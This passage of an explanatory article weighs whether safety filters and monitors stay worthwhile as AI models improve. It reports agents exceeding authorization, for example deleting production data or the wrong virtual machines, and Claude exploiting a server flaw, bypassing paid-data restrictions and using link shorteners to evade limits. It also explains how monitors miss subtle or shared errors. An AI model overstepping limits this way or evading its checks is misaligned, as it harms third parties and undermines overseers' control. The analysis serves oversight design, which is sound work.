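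Newer models have generally been more careful, but a developer can't assume that the next one will be. Comparisons between models from different companies give even less reason to treat competence as a substitute for a filter. Qu and colleagues ran three models in four agent products on benign tasks and measured how often each combination did something the user hadn't authorized.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
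|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped most often in Claude Code and least often in Codex CLI. The software around the model affected the results more than the model did. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had by far the lowest rates and completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, not counting runs that timed out. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for scenarios likely to provoke this behavior, found it in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of product and model.

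### More actions and more access

A model that can do more also acts more often. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of infrastructure task, such as deleting old branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly the user stated the action, the target and the stakes. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed anything it shouldn't have.

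| | DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Did the task and nothing else | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Overstepped | 46.3% | 27.0% |
| Asked the user a question | 1.7% | 44.5% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes of the five combinations tested and also the most oversteps. DeepSeek-v4 and Haiku each overstepped about 56% of the time when they acted, but DeepSeek-v4 acted on 83% of the requests, while Haiku acted on 48% and often asked a question instead. DeepSeek-v4 would rank first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks, even though it would give a filter many more oversteps to catch.

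Longer tasks can offset a lower error rate. If an agent errs on 1% of its actions and a task takes 20 of them, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. If a better agent errs on 0.1% but takes on tasks with 200 actions, the chance is still about 18%. The filter is as useful per task as before, but at a false-block rate of 0.4%, the average number of false blocks per task rises from 0.08 to 0.8.

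Text answers can follow the same pattern. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which users had reported factual errors and found its individual claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often because they made more claims, so a reader who needs the whole answer to be right gained very little.

Each error can also do more harm, because people give a model more access once they trust it. In 2026 an agent working for PocketOS was supposed to change only a test environment but deleted the production database and its backups. If the error rate falls to a tenth but the average error does ten times as much harm, the total harm stays the same, and so does the benefit of a filter with the same recall.

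Agents don't reliably become more careful as the stakes rise. In the infrastructure tasks, they acted on 65.5% of requests when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. When agents were asked to change a single item, such as a branch or a build file, they exceeded the permitted scope in 14–38% of runs, depending on the type of task. For systems that control live traffic or capacity, the rates were 60% and 77%, because one change there can affect everything connected to it.

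Trust can also lead users to remove the filter. Vaughan points out that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 happened with full access and no sandbox, so nothing was in place to catch the error. Nobody has published how many people used each mode, so we can't tell from these reports how much the protections reduce the risk.

### Claude on real websites

A more competent model can also cause an accident where a weaker one would have failed in the attempt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of incident on real websites and systems, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening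 services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

A model that didn't know how to exploit the flaw would have received an error message, and nobody outside Anthropic would have noticed. But some of these accidents took no special skill. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it might have information about the case. Its mistake was submitting a web form, which is easy to do.

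Anthropic says the incidents had minimal impact. Its report describes cases but gives no rates, so it can't show whether newer models cause such incidents more or less often. But the incidents do show that people other than the agent's user need protection, since a police department that receives a false tip has no say in whether the user runs a filter.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for similar cases in about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the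 same four incidents and no others as severe.

Very rare errors are difficult to filter for. A filter that blocked everything the first scan flagged would have interrupted 1.9% of all the work to prevent four incidents. A scan done afterward interrupts nobody, so it can be much less precise.

Anthropic has added filters in response to its more capable models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task does little harm here because no customer is waiting for the result. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra in public use, even though Astra is less prone to destructive actions than its predecessor. The monitor checks for signs that an agent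 is exceeding the user's instructions and can pause or end its work, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Errors that are harder to spot

The break-even calculation assumed that a filter catches the same share of errors after the model improves. But if training removes the obvious errors first, the filter will catch a smaller share of what remains. The two modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0 are an example. OpenAI trained the thinking mode, which reasons before it draws, to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, so it produced far fewer unsafe ones than the other mode from the same adversarial prompts.

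| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The share of bad pictures fell by about 70%, but the filters' miss rate more than tripled, so the share of bad pictures that got past the filters barely changed. The effect could be smaller for accidents. Still, a developer who assumed that recall would stay at 96% would have expected that share to fall by about 70% with the better model.

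OpenAI's monitor for coding agents has a similar weakness. It caught clearly severe cases 97.6% of the time, in ten attempts at each of 21 real transcripts, but recognized only 69% of 63 borderline cases as severe. If better models make fewer blatant mistakes, borderline cases will make up a larger share of the total.

A subtle error occurred during GPT-5.6's internal testing. A user had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, deleted three others without asking, and later admitted that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. A checker that compared only the type of action requested with the type of action taken could easily approve this, because only the machine names differed. Claude's use of link shorteners could also defeat a check, because a shortened link hides its destination.

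### When the model and its checker share mistakes

Many filters are language models themselves, often from the same company as the model they check. If both share a false belief or make the same wrong assumption, the checker will approve the error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

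The overlap was greater between models from the same developer, but it was also high between large, accurate models from different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure of similarity that corrects for the agreement expected from two models' accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

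This could undo much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose the error rate falls to 0.1%, leaving 100 errors in 100,000 actions. Suppose also that the checker shares the misunderstanding behind 60 of them and catches only 12 of those. It catches 83% of the other 40, or about 33, so its overall recall is 45% instead of 83%. In the earlier example, where an error did as much harm as 20 false blocks, the break-even error rate rises from 0.084% to about 0.16%. An error rate of 0.1% was just above the old break-even rate but is below the new one, so the filter is no longer worth running.

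The remaining errors are just as harmful as before, so the developer still needs some protection against them. It needs to be a different kind, such as a sandbox or a fixed rule against deleting production data, because these don't depend on a model's judgment. A checker from another company might help a little, but less so if the most accurate models tend to fail on the same cases.

These studies mostly used questions with a fixed set of answers, which is a different task from approving an action. A checker can also avoid an agent's mistake because it has different information, which is partly why Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. In Yang and colleagues' tests, every product paired its agent with a checker from the same developer, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. But shared mistakes probably weren't the main cause of those checkers' misses, since stating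 the authorization scope prevented most of them and using a stronger checker did not.

### Google Photos and the gorilla label

A block can remain in place long after the model has improved. In June 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. Google apologized and stopped the app from using the label at all.

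Wired tested Google Photos with more than 40,000 pictures of animals in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018). The app found many species, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing. The latest test with a clear result is in the New York Times article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023), where the app still couldn't find gorillas. Google said the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. Google has since added a search feature based on its Gemini models, so the block may no longer apply everywhere.

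Image recognition improved greatly between 2015 and 2023, and the original error had very likely become much rarer. But the break-even formula shows why Google might have kept the block. Blocking the whole label catches every error and also stops every correct use, so *r* and *f* are both 1. If the block costs nothing to run, the break-even error rate becomes *C* / (*C* + *H*). If calling a person a gorilla does 10,000 times as much harm as failing to find a picture from the zoo, the block is worthwhile as long as more than about one in 10,000 "gorilla" labels would be applied to a person.

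Google would find it hard to prove that the error rate had fallen below that level. Even if it tested 30,000 labels and found no errors, the true rate could still be about one in 10,000. Google also has an incentive to keep the block, because one mistake would make headlines around the world, while most people who can't find their gorilla pictures won't mind much. OpenAI's block on certain names similarly lasted for years.

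A narrower filter might have kept most of the label's benefit. For example, the app could have hidden the label only when a separate check found a person in the picture. That check would have had to recognize Black faces reliably, which the original system failed to do, but Google could have tested it without showing anyone the results.

To decide whether a block is still needed, a developer has to measure the model's errors with the block turned off. OpenAI does this for some risks by having a new model rewrite the last answer in real ChatGPT conversations and checking the results before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that the share of answers with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. These figures include answers to users who wanted that content, so they don't measure accidents alone. Running the same test only on innocent requests would show whether the model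 still made enough accidental errors to justify a filter.

### Why misuse filters may need to block more

A more competent model is a reason for a misuse filter to block more. Better training can reduce the model's own mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who want harmful help, and it makes that help more useful to them. If the harm from an answer rises tenfold, the threshold for blocking falls to about a tenth of what it was.

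OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures, such as infographics, that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made in response to dangerous requests. A few were accurate enough that they might help a beginner, so OpenAI wrote a new biology policy for images and applied it to all of the system's inputs and outputs. OpenAI would have had less reason to do this if the model had garbled the text in its diagrams.

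Fable 5 launched with broad blocks to address the same problem, and OpenAI did something similar with cybersecurity. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. Those users can retry the request on a less capable model.

A new model can therefore justify both a looser accident filter and a stricter misuse filter. If the two filters share a threshold, they could block innocent requests more often than before, even though the model is less likely to make a mistake on them.
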